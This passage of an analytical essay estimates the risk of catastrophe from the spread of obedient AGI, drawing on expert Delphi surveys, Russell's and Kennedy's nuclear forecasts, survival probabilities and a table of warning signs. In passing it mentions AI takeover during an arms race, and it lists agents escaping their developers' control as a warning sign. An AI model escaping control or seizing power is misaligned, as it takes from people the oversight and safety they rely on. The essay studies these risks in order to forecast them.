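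The 58 per cent is a poor guide to the danger from obedient AGI. The post's writer told a commenter that the most likely result was an AI takeover while nations were trying to beat one another, whereas Herd's argument assumes that AGI obeys. But the 17 per cent for unipolar success could include a stable human dictatorship. The multipolar outcomes include a single superintelligence that serves all the nuclear powers, which is very different from each having its own.

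*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, then revise them after reading one another's reasons. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

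The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for four of the 24 risks, first if governments and companies carry on as they are, and then if they take practical and cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Present practices | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

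These risks all bear on proliferation, but adding their probabilities would be a mistake. The risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and the $100 billion threshold is even lower, so the chance of extinction could be close to zero even if a catastrophe on this scale were certain.

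The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they claimed expertise in. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. But the surveys ended before the large gains in AI hacking in April 2026, which might have made the experts more pessimistic.

Estimates vary widely with the definition of disaster. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths estimated the probability by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

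| Estimate | What happens | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | AI destroys or disempowers humanity | The transition to superintelligence |
| 18% | Concentrated power causes catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths | Five years from late 2025 |
| About 3% | AI causes human extinction | This century |

The average of these three figures is 26 per cent, but that is not the probability of any event. None of the figures is an estimate of P, because none is conditional on AGI obeying its controllers.

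### How two nuclear forecasts fared

One way to test this method is to check earlier forecasts about the spread of dangerous weapons. Bertrand Russell expected extinction, barbarism or world government by the end of the twentieth century, and none of them happened. His forecast is hard to score because he made an exception for "something quite unforeseeable", but the wording suggests that he thought one of the three very likely.

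Russell's main error was to overlook the possibility that armed rivals could survive without fighting a nuclear war or forming a single government. Orwell had already described this possibility in *Future of Socialism* (1947), where he considered a world in which everyone was too afraid of atomic weapons to use them. He thought this would be the worst outcome of all, because it would leave two or three vast tyrannies that could not conquer one another or be overthrown by a revolt. Orwell was right that the nuclear powers might refrain from using their weapons, but wrong about what would follow. Much of the world stayed free, and one of the two largest blocs collapsed.

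UnHerd lists several reasons why Russell may have been wrong, including deterrence, the value of trade and the burden of building a whole arsenal and the means to launch it. For most countries the effort was not worth it. Many more groups might want an AGI, because it would earn money for its owner, whereas a bomb only costs money.

Unlike Russell, who worried about war between the great powers, President Kennedy worried about how many countries would have the bomb, and his figures are easier to check. In a debate in October 1960, he said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). By March 1963 he had moved to a later date, saying that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or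 25, according to the transcript in HistoryCentral's *Press Conference March 21, 1963* (1963).

*JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) counts five nuclear states when countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and nine in 2012, the same number as today. However, Kennedy's forecast for 1970 included the condition "unless we are successful", and governments did act. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1965 a committee warned President Johnson that the world was approaching a point of no return, and the treaty followed three years later. Kennedy's forecast may have helped prevent what it predicted, so its failure is weak evidence that nuclear weapons would have stopped spreading without any effort.

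The 1960 forecast's error is harder to excuse, because the forecast covered only four years and had no such condition. Kennedy may have meant countries that could build a bomb rather than countries that had one. The gap between those two numbers is still large, since Gard thinks many nations could develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons at very short notice. A forecast of AI proliferation has the same ambiguity unless it specifies whether a group must already have an AGI or only be able to get one.

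These two cases don't prove that people always exaggerate. Writers remember Russell's forecast partly because it failed so clearly, and if human life had ended in the twentieth century, nobody would be left to check his forecast.

### How much reassurance survival gives

At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no two have fought a nuclear war. The next table shows how likely those 77 years without nuclear war were at different levels of yearly risk.

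| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

A yearly risk of 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with this record. But the record is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. The difference matters because the chance of war over the next century would be 10 per cent at the lower rate and 63 per cent at the higher one.

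Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about risks that would have killed everyone, because people can only observe a history in which someone survived. This problem is smaller for nuclear war, since RAND's team expected some people to survive it.

Close calls are evidence about the risk that a count of peaceful years leaves out. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Russell wrote in *The Last Essay* that both sides in the Cuban missile crisis were willing to fight, and that the world survived only because Khrushchev's nerve failed at the last possible moment. He asked, "Can we count on this always happening?"

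More frequent crises would make war more likely, even if leaders handled each one just as well. Suppose a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis comes once every 20 years and has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war. The chance of getting through a decade without war is then about 95 per cent. If AGI brought one such crisis every year, that chance would fall to about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Leaders might handle crises better with practice, or worse if they had less time to think.

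### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Some of Kennedy's reasoning carries over to AI. He pointed out in 1963 that a country might test only 10 or 15 times and have weapons far weaker than the latest American ones, but still two or three times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. A group whose AGI is a year behind the most advanced systems could likewise be dangerous.

The ways of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and AI are less similar. The superpowers spent years arguing over inspections of nuclear tests, and by March 1963 they were disputing whether to have seven or three. They eventually banned the tests that other countries could detect from a distance and allowed underground ones, because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. A developer can train and test an AI inside an ordinary-looking building, so an agreement on AI would probably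 need the kind of inspection that the superpowers failed to agree on. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, inspectors can control only the chips that run it.

Governments also had time to adapt to nuclear weapons. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and no country had built a reliable shield against a large missile attack, so the basis of deterrence stayed the same for decades. New AI models come out every few months, so a balance of power that deters everyone one year may not exist the next.

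Other differences make AI look safer than nuclear weapons. An AGI might repair software, design vaccines or help verify a treaty for a threatened country, none of which a bomb can do. Most people who obtain an AGI will want it for ordinary work. Overall, nuclear history is evidence that governments can manage a few visible, slowly changing rivals, but weaker evidence that they could manage thousands of hidden ones.

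### Signs that should change the estimate

Forecasters can decide in advance what they would count as evidence, which makes it harder to explain away bad news later. The table lists observations relevant to each input.

| Input | Should raise it | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups control AGI | Developers keep publishing models a few months behind the frontier; thieves copy a leading model's weights | Washington and Beijing take over their leading AI companies; Chinese developers stop publishing weights; one project's lead grows from weeks to a year |
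| Attack beats defence | Hackers use AI to exploit flaws faster than owners repair them; novices with AI complete harmless versions of the steps needed to make a pathogen; a navy learns to track missile submarines reliably | Hospitals and water companies repair flaws before open models can find them; factories can supply a new vaccine within weeks; every DNA supplier screens its orders |
| Somebody strikes or loses control | Armies let AI order retaliation without a human; leaders come to believe that one strike could disable every rival; agents repeatedly escape their developers' control | Rivals use an incident channel to settle a real accident; inspectors find a reliable way to verify what an AGI will do; controllers build backups that would survive an attack |
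| Nobody can undo the result | Robots run mines, power stations and chip factories without people; a ruler replaces soldiers and police with machines that obey one person | Governments stock isolated refuges; courts gain the power to audit and switch off government AI; several countries keep independent means of defence |

The number of controllers affects the third row as well as the first, because it changes both the chance that at least one is hostile and the fear of being struck.

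Some signs would change several inputs at once because they concern the speed of progress. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, high-quality training data runs out, AI agents still lose track of long tasks, and investors stop paying for larger data centres. If all of this happened, defenders would have more time and the last three inputs should all fall. However, AISI's July 2026 hacking tests already cast doubt on the idea that agents will keep losing track of long tasks.

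How far an observation should move an estimate depends on how much likelier the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster using the middle set sees something that is twice as likely if attack beats defence as if it does not. The odds that attack wins rise from 2:3 to 4:3, so a rises from 40 to 57 per cent and the overall estimate from 4.2 to 6 per cent. A second report of the same incident should barely change the estimate further.

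Some events raise one input and lower another. If the US government took control of every American AI company, g would fall because there would be fewer controllers, but u might rise because a president would have fewer independent rivals. If the takeover cut g from 0.7 to 0.5 and raised u from 0.3 to 0.5, the product would rise from 4.2 to 5 per cent, even before adding the chance that a sole controller became a tyrant.
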